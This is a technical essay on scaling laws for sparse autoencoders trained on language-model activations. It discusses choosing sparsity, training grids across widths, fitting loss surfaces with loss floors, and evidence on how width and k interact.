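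Tilting the first latent towards the second feature, so that it mixes the two in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, raises the error from 0 to 0.308 when the first feature is alone but lowers it from 1 to 0.077 when both are present. The average error is now (0.4 × 0.308) + (0.4 × 0.077) = 0.154, less than half its previous value. An even better dictionary for this example has one latent for the first feature and one for the pair. It brings the error to zero, but still has no latent for the second feature on its own.

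The paper also proves a more general version for TopK autoencoders with perpendicular features and matching encoder and decoder directions. Whenever some inputs contain more features than k allows, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. This happened in a toy model with five features and a true L0 of 2. The autoencoder started at the correct solution with its L0 set to 1.8, and training mixed the features.

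In a larger toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder trained at L0 = 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. A companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, extends the comparison to L0 = 1, where the trained latents bear almost no relation to the true features but still reconstruct the data better than the correct dictionary does. A researcher choosing between these dictionaries by their error at a given L0 would reject the correct one.

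If L0 is instead too high, the autoencoder can reconstruct the data well in several ways and may learn one that mixes features. In the 50-feature model, many latents were still correct at L0 = 18, whereas every latent was affected at L0 = 5. Errors from a high L0 were also easier to undo. An autoencoder learned the correct features when L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11, but did not fully recover when L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11.

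### Looking for the right value in language models

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so *Sparse but Wrong* uses an indirect sign, the overlap between latents' directions. This overlap increases if many latents contain traces of the same features. The paper measures it by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. In the toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0.

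They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can identify a concept, peaked at around the same L0. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which the authors consider too low.

The evidence suggests a value near 200 but is imprecise. In one Gemma layer the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the authors recommend their measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. At L0 = 750 in another layer, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. The authors suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single value would suit the whole dictionary.

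Smaller values of k do better on other measures. Balagansky and colleagues studied the same Gemma model, at about the same depth as one of these experiments, and scored each latent by whether an automatically written explanation could predict when it was active. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained at k = 32 scored better than those trained at k = 128. This need not contradict an optimum near 200, because a latent can be easy to describe and still be a poor detector of the concept a researcher cares about. Their autoencoder trained at all values of k up to 128 scored almost as well with 128 active latents as with 32, so at least part of the usual drop in score at higher k comes from the training method.

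Benchmark scores may not settle the disagreement. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the quality measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders. Two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed several checks at their usual settings, and he advises against using them. The remaining measures also had problems with noise and with distinguishing better autoencoders from worse ones. A small difference in score between k = 64 and k = 128 is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

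Some methods try to avoid choosing a single k. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports that, in the 20-feature toy model, training on a low-L0 loss and a high-L0 loss together recovered the true features when the two were suitably weighted. OpenAI's Multi-TopK has a similar form, although Gao and colleagues introduced it to make k adjustable after training.

Yao and colleagues instead vary k with the text. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate the complexity of passages from 0 to 10, trained a linear model to predict the rating from the language model's activations, and converted the prediction into a k for each input. In one example k ranged from 103 to 394. They report better reconstruction and interpretability than with a fixed k, but someone still has to set the minimum and maximum k. Better reconstruction can also come from mixing features, so it doesn't show that the chosen values of k are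 right.

### How the right k depends on width

In the toy experiments, the right L0 depends on the dictionary's width. *Sparse but Wrong* includes a test with only 25 latents for 50 features. A dictionary that small does best by representing the most frequent features, so its target L0 should be the average number of those features present, which is 7.6 rather than 11. The overlap between latents was lowest near 7.6, although some mixing remained because the dictionary was too narrow.

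A larger synthetic test is consistent with this. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features, with an average of 34 active at once. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. An L0 of 25, well below the true average of 34, seemed to suit most of the designs. Raising L0 made latents catch more occurrences of their features but also produced more false alarms, so choosing L0 involved a trade-off even with the true features known.

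The same experiments give another reason not to judge an autoencoder by reconstruction error alone. One design, which picks its active latents one after another instead of all at once, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstruction further but made the matches worse.

If the right k also rises with width in real models, a scaling curve at a fixed k of 32 might compare a narrow autoencoder close to its right k with a much wider one far below it. The wider one could then reduce its loss more by mixing features, so some of the fall in loss with width would come from better mixtures instead of newly separated features. No one has tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoders. The equation can still predict their reconstruction error accurately, but a lower predicted loss at the same k is not by itself evidence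 of a more faithful dictionary.

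## Training a grid of autoencoders and fitting the surface

OpenAI's coefficients describe one layer of GPT-4, so anyone working with another model or layer has to refit the surface. To do this, they train autoencoders at several widths and values of k, measure each one's error on the same held-out tokens, and regress the log of the error on the logs of n and k. Most mistakes that spoil the fit are made in choosing the widths and how long to train each autoencoder.

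### Choosing the widths and values of k

At a fixed k, a no-floor fit is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so two widths determine it. A second value of k gives a second line, and the difference between the two slopes gives γ. Four autoencoders are therefore enough to determine all four parameters, but the surface then passes exactly through every point, so there is no data left to test it. A third width is needed to check whether the lines are straight, and a third k to check whether the exponent changes in proportion to ln k.

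The with-floor form has three unknowns at each k (A, α and B), so losses at two widths aren't enough to determine them. At k = 32, OpenAI's equation predicts losses of 0.507 for 16,384 latents and 0.419 for 131,072. Each row of this table describes a curve that passes exactly through both points.

| Assumed floor | Width exponent | Loss at 46,341 latents | Loss at 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
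| 0 | 0.092 | 0.461 | 0.346 |
| 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.459 | 0.356 |
| 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.457 | 0.368 |

To estimate a floor, the range of widths matters more than their number. A third autoencoder with a width midway between the first two would barely help, because the three predictions differ by less than 1% at that width. They differ by about 6% at eight times the larger width.

In principle, extra values of k could make up for a missing width, because the form gives A, α and B only two coefficients each. But the estimate of the floor would then depend on slight curvature in k, and the total loss in OpenAI's equation is almost straight in k. Zaher and colleagues treat the surface with a floor as unidentifiable at the many Gemma 2 layers where they had only two widths. They fitted the four-parameter form at every layer and the six-parameter form at the six layers with three or more widths.

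A wide range of widths also makes the exponent less sensitive to noise. Suppose changing the random seed moves the loss by about 0.5%. An exponent calculated from two widths, n₁ and n₂, then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.005 / ln(n₂/n₁), which is 0.010 if n₂ is double n₁ and 0.003 if it is eight times n₁. In OpenAI's fit, doubling k changes the exponent by only 0.029, so noise could hide much of the interaction between k and width if the widths are closely spaced.

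Measuring this noise requires training some cells of the grid more than once. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), which reviews advice on estimating scaling laws, notes that several small models sometimes give a better estimate than one large model because results vary between seeds. Each of the paper's own models was trained five times. Repeating the narrowest autoencoders in the grid takes the least compute.

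The values of k should also cover a wide range, each at least double the last, but stay well below d_model. If the largest k is too high, its line flattens while the others stay steep, as happened at k = 512 in OpenAI's GPT-2 small autoencoders.

### Training every width to the same point

Training every autoencoder on the same number of tokens favours narrow ones, which need fewer tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grows roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the autoencoder's width. With the GPT-4 exponent, doubling the width takes 1.57 times as many tokens, and an eightfold increase takes 3.9 times as many.

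Doubling the width also roughly doubles the compute per token, so the compute needed for convergence roughly triples. In a series of widths that double each time, the widest autoencoder uses about two thirds of the total compute. The widest run is the worst one to stop early, even though doing so would save the most compute.

Data from *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) show how much difference this can make. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with an average of 32 active latents on Llama-3.1 8B, using three token budgets, and reported explained variance, which is 1 minus the normalised MSE. The exponents in the last column come from converting their best result at each setting back to an error and drawing a straight line between the narrowest and widest dictionaries.

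| Training tokens | Error at 16,000 latents | Error at 128,000 latents | Apparent width exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.361 | 0.327 | 0.047 |
| 640 million | 0.348 | 0.289 | 0.089 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.103 |

The exponent more than doubles, although the model, layer, widths and sparsity stay the same. Almost all of the change comes from the wide dictionary, because the narrow one hardly improves after 640 million tokens. Even at the largest budget, the exponent falls from 0.12 for the first doubling of width to 0.08 for the last. A loss floor and an undertrained wide dictionary would both bend the curve this way, so these data can't distinguish them.

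Training to convergence avoids the problem, but it needs an explicit stopping rule. Gao and colleagues don't give the size of their tolerance. Zaher and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on synthetic data, measured the error on fresh points every 500 steps. They counted a run as converged when the error improved by less than 1% over four consecutive measurements, or fell below 0.001. They used this rule and a limit of 20,000 steps at every width.

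A rule like this can still stop a run too soon if the learning rate is low, since slow progress looks like convergence. The learning rate therefore has to suit the width. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges is proportional to 1/√n, so an autoencoder 16 times as wide has a maximum rate a quarter as large. They also found that the rate that gives the lowest converged loss is about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed compute budget. They swept learning rates at small widths and extrapolated the trend to large ones.

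A single learning rate doesn't suit the whole grid. If it is too high for the widest autoencoder, the loss there can end up above that of a narrower one. If it is low enough for the widest, the narrow ones take much longer to train than they need to. In one sweep by Gao and colleagues, covering widths from 2,048 to 65,536, convergence took between 0.6 billion and 7.9 billion tokens, and runs with higher learning rates generally needed fewer. They warn that this makes their individual estimates noisy, especially for GPT-4. The exponents of 0.6 and 0.65 are useful for planning a budget, but each run still has to be checked for convergence. The trend must also break eventually, since the number of tokens on which each latent is active would otherwise approach zero.

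Converged losses also depend less on the details of training. In OpenAI's experiments, batch size and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) substantially affected the best loss for a given amount of compute, but had little effect on the converged loss. Two groups with different training set-ups are therefore more likely to get similar losses if both train to convergence.

A researcher who can't train every width to convergence can increase the number of tokens in proportion to n^0.65, so that each width gets about the same fraction of the tokens it needs. The largest published Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on fewer tokens than this rule calls for. Any law fitted to such a family describes the autoencoders as trained, and its exponent may well be lower than it would be at convergence.

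### Counting the latents that work

Dead latents also flatten the curve, but only if their share changes with width. If 20% of latents are dead at every width, the live width is always 0.8n, so the line shifts sideways but keeps its slope. In the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, the dead share rose with width, so the nominal width grew by a factor of 34 but the live width by only about 12. A power law in live latents would then appear to have 71% of its true exponent when fitted against nominal width.

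It helps to record the share of dead latents in every autoencoder and repeat the fit with the number of live latents in place of n. If the exponent changes noticeably, the dead latents need fixing before anyone interprets it. OpenAI's extra loss term for dead latents adds about 10% to training compute. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 small, the number of dead latents generally spiked early in training and then fell, so stopping a run early can leave more dead latents as well as a higher error.

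### Reusing stored activations

A grid needs many training runs on the same activations, which take a lot of space to store. Koriagin and colleagues used 1.28 billion activations, which fill 9.5 TiB at 8 KiB each. They asked how many distinct activations an autoencoder needs if it can train on each one several times.

The main grid has 96 runs, covering every combination of four widths from 16,000 to 128,000, three training budgets, and eight buffer sizes. A buffer is the stored set of unique activations. Buffers ranged from 1/128 of the training budget, which the autoencoder went through 128 times, to the full budget, which it went through once.

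Small buffers gave worse reconstructions. With a budget of 128 million tokens and 32,000 latents, explained variance was 0.587 with 1 million unique activations and 0.661 with all 128 million. But the improvement levelled off well before every activation was unique. At the largest budget, 20 million unique activations were enough to bring the 16,000-latent autoencoder within 0.005 of its best explained variance. The number needed doubled with each doubling of width, reaching 160 million at 128,000 latents.

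One reason is that a buffer may not contain every feature. If tokens were independent, a feature that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens would be missing from about 14% of 20-million-token buffers, and repeating those buffers would not help the autoencoder learn it.

Koriagin and colleagues summarise the results in a data-constrained law. Some of their letters clash with those used here for other quantities, so this version changes them:

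explained variance = E − P · n^(−p) − Q · N_eff^(−q)

N_eff = U · [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

R\* = c · n^(−g)

U is the number of unique activations, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. N_eff is the effective number of activations, which gives each later repeat less weight. R\* sets how quickly that weight falls. The fitted constants are E = 0.760, P = 0.328, p = 0.486, Q = 0.440, q = 0.477, c = 103.3 and g = 0.526. They reproduce the measured values when n is in thousands and N_eff is in millions.

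With 32,000 latents, a buffer of 40 million unique activations and a training budget of 640 million, R is 15, R\* is 16.7 and N_eff is 436 million. According to the law, training on this buffer gives an explained variance only 0.004 lower than training on 640 million fresh activations. At 128,000 latents, R\* falls to 8.1 and N_eff to 312 million. A buffer of constant size therefore hurts the wide autoencoders most and flattens the curve, just as a constant token budget does.

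The tolerance of 0.005 is also loose for estimating an exponent. If the autoencoder with 128,000 latents fell short by that much and the one with 16,000 didn't, the exponent from the table above would drop from 0.103 to about 0.094. Fitting a scaling law therefore requires a larger buffer than the paper recommends for ordinary training.

The levelling off also appeared at two other layers of Llama-3.1 8B, in three Qwen3 models, with TopK and JumpReLU, and on mathematical text and Python code. These extra tests used only a width of 32,000. Sparsity (k) was fixed at 32 throughout the main grid, so the law doesn't include k or show whether the required buffer changes with it. No run used more than 1.28 billion tokens, and several of OpenAI's needed more than that to converge.

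### Measuring error at a common L0

The error should be measured on activations that no autoencoder saw in training, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists among standard practices. Every autoencoder should be tested on the same tokens, so that differences between samples aren't mistaken for differences between widths.

In autoencoders that don't fix k, L0 differs slightly from width to width. The surface fit can use the measured values directly, because regression doesn't require a regular grid, but comparing widths at a single k requires interpolating to a common L0.

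Gao and colleagues joined the measured points with straight lines on logarithmic axes. Zaher and colleagues used PCHIP, a smooth interpolation method that has no settings to tune and doesn't create peaks or dips absent from the data. They tested it by removing one measured L0 at a time and predicting the loss there from the remaining points. The median R² was 0.998 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.9996 for 9B, so interpolation added very little error in most cases.

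Interpolation adds no information, however. Interpolating the results from five autoencoders to nine evenly spaced values of k gives the regression nine points but only five independent results, so standard errors calculated from the nine points will be too small. The common values of k should also stay within the range that every width covers, since going outside it would be extrapolation.

### Fitting the four- and six-parameter forms

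In the no-floor form, ln L is a linear function of ln n, ln k and their product, so ordinary least squares gives the four coefficients directly. Fitting ln L instead of L makes a 2% error count the same at a loss of 0.6 as at 0.3. It helps to subtract their averages from ln n and ln k before fitting. The predictions don't change, but the coefficient on ln n becomes minus the width exponent at a typical k, instead of at k = 1, where there are no data.

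The form with a floor isn't linear in its parameters, so the fit needs a numerical search. Leaving out the floor avoids the search, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that, for language models, this can underestimate exponents by more than a factor of two. Zaher and colleagues minimised the squared error in ln L over all six parameters with Nelder–Mead, a search method that doesn't need derivatives. They ran it from eight starting points, including OpenAI's published coefficients, and kept the solution with the lowest error.

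Fitting the surface from several starting points helps avoid a poor solution and shows whether the data determine the parameters. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that when several sets of parameters fit equally well, the result depends on the choice of optimiser. If two starts reach almost the same error with floors of 0.05 and 0.20, the data don't determine the floor, and reporting only the slightly better fit would be misleading.

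Sensible starting points are easy to find, because the rest of the surface is linear once the floor is known. Koriagin and colleagues used a similar shortcut for their own law, solving for three linear parameters by least squares at each trial value of the others. For the joint law in n and k, the procedure looks like this:

```
for each autoencoder, record n, k (or measured L0), held-out loss L,
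    tokens trained and share of dead latents

x = ln n − average(ln n)
y = ln k − average(ln k)

NO FLOOR (4 parameters)
    regress ln L on 1, x, y, x·y

WITH FLOOR (6 parameters)
    for each trial floor B(k) = exp(ζ + η ln k):
        skip it if B(k) ≥ L for any autoencoder
        regress ln(L − B(k)) on 1, x, y, x·y    → starting values
        minimise the sum of (ln L − ln predicted L)²
            over all six parameters
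    keep the best solution
    list all others with nearly the same error

CHECKS
    plot residuals against ln n and against ln k
    for each width: refit without it, then predict it
    1,000 times: add seed-sized noise to ln L and refit
    compare AIC with rival forms
```

The regression on ln(L − B) supplies only the starting values. It would be a poor final fit because the lowest losses are close to the floor B, so subtracting B magnifies their noise.

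### Filters that discard inconvenient points

Sometimes a wider autoencoder has a higher loss than a narrower one at the same k. No positive values of A, α and B allow this, so Zaher and colleagues removed such points before fitting the with-floor surface. They used three filters:

- At each k, drop widths at which the loss rises with n.
- At each k, drop widths at which the local exponent is implausible or increases with n.
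- At each layer, drop values of k that break a steady trend in the exponent.

Across the six layers, 193 of 212 points (91%) remained. Most of the discarded points came from autoencoders with the two largest widths, about 524,000 and 1 million, which were also the furthest from convergence.

Zaher and colleagues justify the filters as consequences of the scaling law, but this means the filters select data that agree with the law being fitted. Suppose the true curve is a pure power law without a floor, with a little noise in each loss. With three evenly spaced widths, the second step will look steeper than the first about half the time. The second filter removes a width in those cases and keeps the cases in which the curve seems to level off, so the remaining points make it look as if there is a floor. The first filter has the opposite bias, since it removes wide autoencoders whose loss came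 out too high but keeps those whose loss came out too low. The third makes the interaction between width and k look more regular than it is.

The filters seem to have little effect on the exponents at any of the 68 layers. Zaher and colleagues report that the analysis is robust to the filters, and the four-parameter fits agree to within 0.01 with slopes taken directly from two widths. The fitted floors deserve more caution because they depend on the widest autoencoders, where the filters removed the most.

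It is better to exclude an autoencoder for a reason other than its loss, such as a large share of dead latents or a failure to meet the stopping rule. If a point looks wrong and no such reason is found, the safest option is to retrain that autoencoder with another seed. If it isn't retrained, the report of the fit should give the coefficients with and without that point.

### Checking the fit

A small average error can hide a systematic one, so the first plot to make is of the residuals (measured minus predicted ln L) against ln n and ln k. Some patterns have likely causes:

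| Pattern in the residuals | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Positive at both ends of the width range, negative in the middle | A no-floor fit to a curve that levels off |
| Positive only at the largest width | Undertraining or dead latents |
| One width too high at every k | A poor learning rate for that width |
| Too little effect of width at the largest k | k too close to d_model |

Errors in the fit can also depend on two variables at once. The data-constrained law has an average error of 0.0048 in explained variance, but Koriagin and colleagues found larger errors at the smallest budget and, at the largest budget, for the narrowest and widest dictionaries. The constants suggest that this is because the law, with fresh activations, adds the effects of width and data separately. It therefore predicts that going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raises explained variance by 0.054 at every budget.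 The measured gains were 0.034 at 128 million tokens, 0.059 at 640 million and 0.067 at 1.28 billion. Width helps more when there is more training, so the law needs a term for the interaction between width and data.

Predicting widths left out of the fit is a harder test. All the autoencoders of one width should be left out together, since leaving out single cells lets the fit interpolate from neighbours at the same width. The widest is the most informative to leave out, because researchers usually want to extrapolate to larger widths. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted their law to the three narrower dictionaries, it predicted the widest one well at 1.28 billion tokens but less accurately at smaller budgets, where that dictionary was undertrained. Predicting the middle budget from the other two was easier, with an error of 0.0031.

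A close fit to known points can be misleading, as Zaher and colleagues show with a different regression. A fourth-degree polynomial in depth explained 94% of the variation in width exponents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, but when they held out blocks of neighbouring layers, its R² was −5.9, far worse than guessing the average.

Bootstrap intervals show how far the coefficients could move by chance. The usual method draws autoencoders with replacement and refits the surface each time, but with only three or four widths, some draws will leave out a width. Adding random noise to every ln L before each refit, with the same spread as the variation between seeds, avoids this. Zaher and colleagues did something similar with their exponents, scaling the noise to the difference between two text corpora. Koriagin and colleagues trained each cell of their grid once and give no error bars. The intervals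 should cover predictions as well as coefficients, because errors in βn and γ can largely cancel within the fitted range.

Information criteria compare different equations fitted to the same points. For m points and p parameters, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is, up to a constant,

m · ln(RSS/m) + 2p

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. Lower is better, and each extra parameter costs 2. Zaher and colleagues compared the with-floor form with three rivals: a sum of two power laws, a curve with a gradual bend, and a version with a squared ln k in the interaction. The with-floor form had the lowest AIC at five of the six layers. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the filters had already removed points that the form couldn't fit, and AIC treats interpolated points as independent.

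Koriagin and colleagues used AIC to decide whether R\* should depend on width. The extra parameter lowered AIC by 77.3. With 96 points, this means the sum of squared residuals fell by more than half, which is strong evidence against a constant R\*. But both versions add the effects of width and data separately, so comparing them couldn't show that an interaction between the two was missing.

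## Testing whether width and k interact

If width and k did not interact, the same width exponent would apply at every k. Without a floor, the joint law would then be a function of width multiplied by a function of k, and a chart of ln L against ln n would show parallel straight lines, one for each k. Doubling the width would cut the loss by the same percentage with 32 active latents as with 512. In OpenAI's fit, γ is −0.042, so the lines are steeper for larger k. Four losses, from two widths at each of two values of k, are enough to check for an interaction.

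### An estimate from four losses

Take two widths, n₁ and n₂, and two values of k, k₁ and k₂, and measure the loss at all four combinations. Then

γ = [ln L(n₂, k₂) − ln L(n₂, k₁) − ln L(n₁, k₂) + ln L(n₁, k₁)] / [ln(n₂/n₁) · ln(k₂/k₁)]

The numerator is zero if the two lines are parallel and negative if the line for the larger k is steeper. OpenAI's equation predicts these losses:

| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 |
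|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.507 | 0.428 |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.336 |
| Width exponent between the two | 0.092 | 0.117 |

The numerator is −1.091 + 0.870 + 0.849 − 0.679 = −0.051. The denominator is ln 8 × ln 4 = 2.883, so γ is about −0.018. The last row of the table gives the same answer, since (0.092 − 0.117) / ln 4 is also −0.018.

With seed noise of 0.5% in each loss, the standard deviation of this estimate is 2 × 0.005 / 2.883 = 0.0035, so an effect of −0.018 is easy to detect. If the grid only doubled the width and k, the denominator would be 0.48 and the standard deviation would be 0.021, larger than the size of the effect.

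A high R² doesn't show that a fit has the interaction right, or that there is no interaction. The best pair of parallel lines through these four points has no interaction, yet it is off by only 1.3% at each point and explains 99% of the variance in ln L.

### How the floor mutes the interaction

The losses come from OpenAI's equation, but the estimate is less than half of OpenAI's γ because those losses include the floor. Subtracting the floor (0.199 at k = 32 and 0.177 at k = 128) leaves reducible losses of 0.308, 0.251, 0.220 and 0.159, and the same formula then gives OpenAI's value of −0.042.

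A floor flattens both lines, but it flattens the steeper one more. The reducible loss falls faster at k = 128, so by 131,072 latents the floor makes up 53% of the total there, compared with 47% at k = 32. Zaher and colleagues give an exact relation between the two exponents. If R₁ and R₂ are the reducible losses at the two widths, then at any fixed k

no-floor exponent = α − ln[(1 + B/R₂) / (1 + B/R₁)] / ln(n₂/n₁)

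In this example, the floor reduces the exponent by 0.070 at k = 32 and by 0.104 at k = 128, which brings the two exponents closer together.

The no-floor γ also depends on which widths are used to calculate it. The table gives its value for three eightfold increases in width, all calculated from OpenAI's equation.

| Widths compared | Exponent at k = 32 | Exponent at k = 128 | No-floor γ |
|---|---|---|---|
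| 2,048 and 16,384 | 0.105 | 0.141 | −0.026 |
| 16,384 and 131,072 | 0.092 | 0.117 | −0.018 |
| 131,072 and 1,048,576 | 0.078 | 0.092 | −0.010 |

When the fit includes the floor, γ is −0.042 in every row. Two groups could study the same model at different widths, leave out the floor, and report values of γ that differ by a factor of 2.6.

A floor can even make width and k appear to interact when they don't interact in the reducible loss. Suppose that at both k = 32 and k = 128, the reducible loss is 0.3 at the smaller width and has an exponent of 0.2, while the floor is 0.2 at k = 32 and 0.1 at k = 128. Over an eightfold increase in width, the apparent exponents are then 0.110 and 0.142, and a fit without a floor gives γ = −0.023. Lines that fan out on the chart are therefore good evidence that width and k interact in the total loss, but a fit must separate out the floor to show that the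 exponent of the reducible loss changes with k.

Zaher and colleagues fitted γ for each layer of Gemma 2 without the floor term, so it is fairer to compare their values with −0.018 than with −0.042.

### Autoencoders trained on text embeddings

An independent test comes from *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, from August 2024. Its TopK autoencoders reconstruct embeddings, vectors of 1,536 numbers that each represent a whole text. The texts are abstracts of scientific papers, 153,000 from machine learning and 272,000 from astrophysics, with a separate set of autoencoders for each subject. The grid covers five widths from 3,072 to 12,288 and four values of k. For each k, the paper fits a power law without a floor:

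| k | Machine learning | Astrophysics |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.67 · n^(−0.13) | 0.61 · n^(−0.12) |
| 32 | 0.56 · n^(−0.14) | 0.49 · n^(−0.13) |
| 64 | 0.60 · n^(−0.17) | 0.46 · n^(−0.15) |
| 128 | 0.51 · n^(−0.18) | 0.31 · n^(−0.13) |

For machine learning the exponent rises at every step. For astrophysics it rises up to k = 64 and then falls back.

The power law's coefficient generally falls as k rises, whereas OpenAI's A(k) doubles between k = 32 and k = 512. The two results are compatible. The coefficient is the height of the fitted line extended back to n = 1. Raising k lowers the line where the data are, which reduces the coefficient, but also makes the line steeper, which increases it. In the machine learning data, going from k = 16 to k = 128 roughly halves the loss at 6,144 latents, while the steeper slope raises the coefficient by a factor of only about 1.55, so the coefficient still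 falls. In OpenAI's equation, going from k = 32 to k = 512 also roughly halves the reducible loss at 131,072 latents, but the slope steepens more and the distance back to n = 1 is longer, which raises the coefficient by a factor of 3.9, so it rises overall.

The paper also lists all 40 losses, so anyone can estimate γ from them directly. Separate four-parameter regressions give −0.019 for the 20 machine learning losses and −0.003 for the astrophysics losses. With noise of about 1% in each loss, the standard error of either estimate is about 0.006, so the first is clearly negative and the second is indistinguishable from zero.

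The astrophysics result depends heavily on the k = 128 row. Leaving it out changes the estimate from −0.003 to −0.026. In that row, the loss rises from 0.1033 to 0.1048 as the width goes from 4,608 to 6,144, which suggests a bad run. There are also signs of dead latents elsewhere in the astrophysics set, although the paper reports none. A latent's density is the share of abstracts on which it is active, and the average log density for the widest autoencoder at k = 16 is −6.27. If every latent were active on at least one of the 272,000 abstracts, the average could not be below −5.43. The machine learning data look cleaner and deserve more weight.

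Every autoencoder trained for about 13,200 steps regardless of width, so the wider ones were probably further from convergence and the exponents are probably too low. This affects γ only if it flattens the lines by different amounts at different k, and the data don't show whether it does.

### A fit with positive width coefficients

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (May 2025) includes an extra variable, g, in its fitted equation. This variable explains why the positive coefficients on ln n and ln n · ln k seem to mean that widening the dictionary increases the error, especially at large k.

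The study asks how well a large autoencoder works after someone throws most of it away. After training, it ranks the latents by their average squared activation and keeps only the first g of them. It also reduces k in proportion, so that k/g stays constant. The fitted reducible loss is

exp(−3.60 + 0.69 ln k + 0.19 ln n + 0.08 ln g + 0.02 ln k ln n − 0.10 ln k ln g)

and the floor is exp(−2.13 − 0.13 ln k). The coefficient of 0.19 therefore describes widening the original dictionary while keeping the same number of latents from it. That could plausibly raise the error. A wider dictionary often splits one feature among several latents, so its first 16,000 latents may cover less than a whole dictionary of 16,000 would.

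OpenAI's law concerns complete dictionaries, for which g = n. Substituting n for g adds the coefficients in pairs, and the width exponent becomes

α(k) = −(0.19 + 0.08) − (0.02 − 0.10) ln k = −0.27 + 0.08 ln k

| k | Progressive-coding fit, full dictionary | OpenAI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.192 |
| 128 | 0.118 | 0.221 |
| 256 | 0.174 | 0.250 |
| 512 | 0.229 | 0.279 |

The effective γ is therefore −0.08, which has the same sign as OpenAI's and nearly twice the magnitude. Below k = 29 the exponent turns negative, which makes no sense for a complete dictionary, so the equation can't be extrapolated that far.

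The size of this γ is much less certain than its sign. Each coefficient has only two decimal places, so rounding alone could shift the exponent at k = 64 by as much as 0.05. The design also makes it hard to separate the variables. In one matched set of autoencoders, k rises with width, from 64 at 16,000 latents to 128 at 32,000 and 256 at 65,000. In the pruned versions, k rises with g.

The individual coefficients also fit poorly with one of the paper's results. They predict that a 65,000-latent dictionary cut down to 16,000 latents has a higher error than a 16,000-latent dictionary trained from scratch, but the cut-down dictionary did better in the paper's direct comparison.

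Training also used only 50 million tokens, taken from an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, far fewer than OpenAI's autoencoders needed to converge. With 65,000 latents and k = 64, the average latent was active about 49,000 times during training, compared with 390,000 times at k = 512. If the rarely active latents were the least well trained, the line for small k would be too flat at large widths, which would exaggerate the interaction.

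Putting the estimates side by side requires keeping the two kinds of γ apart:

| Autoencoders | Widths | k | No-floor γ | With-floor γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from OpenAI's equation | 16,384 and 131,072 | 32 and 128 | −0.018 | −0.042 |
| Machine learning embeddings | 3,072 to 12,288 | 16 to 128 | −0.019 | not fitted |
| Astrophysics embeddings | 3,072 to 12,288 | 16 to 128 | −0.003 | not fitted |
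| Gemma 2 2B, from the progressive-coding equation | 16,384 and 65,536 | 64 and 256 | −0.062 | −0.08 |

All the values are negative, though one is too close to zero to count, and their sizes differ widely.

### Why width should matter more at larger k

One reason to expect a negative γ is that increasing the width adds more choice of subspaces when k is larger. An autoencoder with n latents and k active ones describes each activation in two steps. It picks k dictionary directions, which span a k-dimensional subspace, and then picks a point in that subspace. The number of possible subspaces is "n choose k", the number of ways to pick k items from n. When n is much larger than k, doubling n multiplies this number by about 2^k, which adds about k bits of choice, or about 32 bits at k = 32 and 128 bits at k = 128.

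Information theory relates bits of choice to error. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, worked out the relation for Gaussian data, meaning random vectors with no preferred direction. Write d for the number of dimensions and C for "n choose k". For any dictionary of n entries, even with a perfect search for the best k of them, they proved that

normalised MSE ≥ (1 − k/d) · (k/d)^(k/(d−k)) · C^(−2/(d−k))

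Only the last factor contains the width. Since C grows roughly as n^k, the bound falls as n^(−2k/(d−k)), and over a long enough range of widths the error can't fall any faster. For k = 32 and d = 768, the exponent is 64/736, or 0.087. (When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, they measured about 0.04.)

This lower bound seems to be close to the error that the best dictionaries can achieve. In simulations with small dictionaries and one or two active entries, Fletcher and colleagues found that the error fell with dictionary size at the predicted rate. Dictionaries with random directions did almost as well as those with directions spread as far apart as possible.

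*Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) showed that the rate is attainable for dictionaries whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Its construction finds the single entry that best matches the vector, subtracts it, and repeats the process on what is left, for k steps in total. Each step multiplies the remaining squared error by n^(−2/d), so the error after k steps is n^(−2k/d). Width and k interact because k appears in the exponent of n. This error is almost the same as the bound when k is small compared with d.

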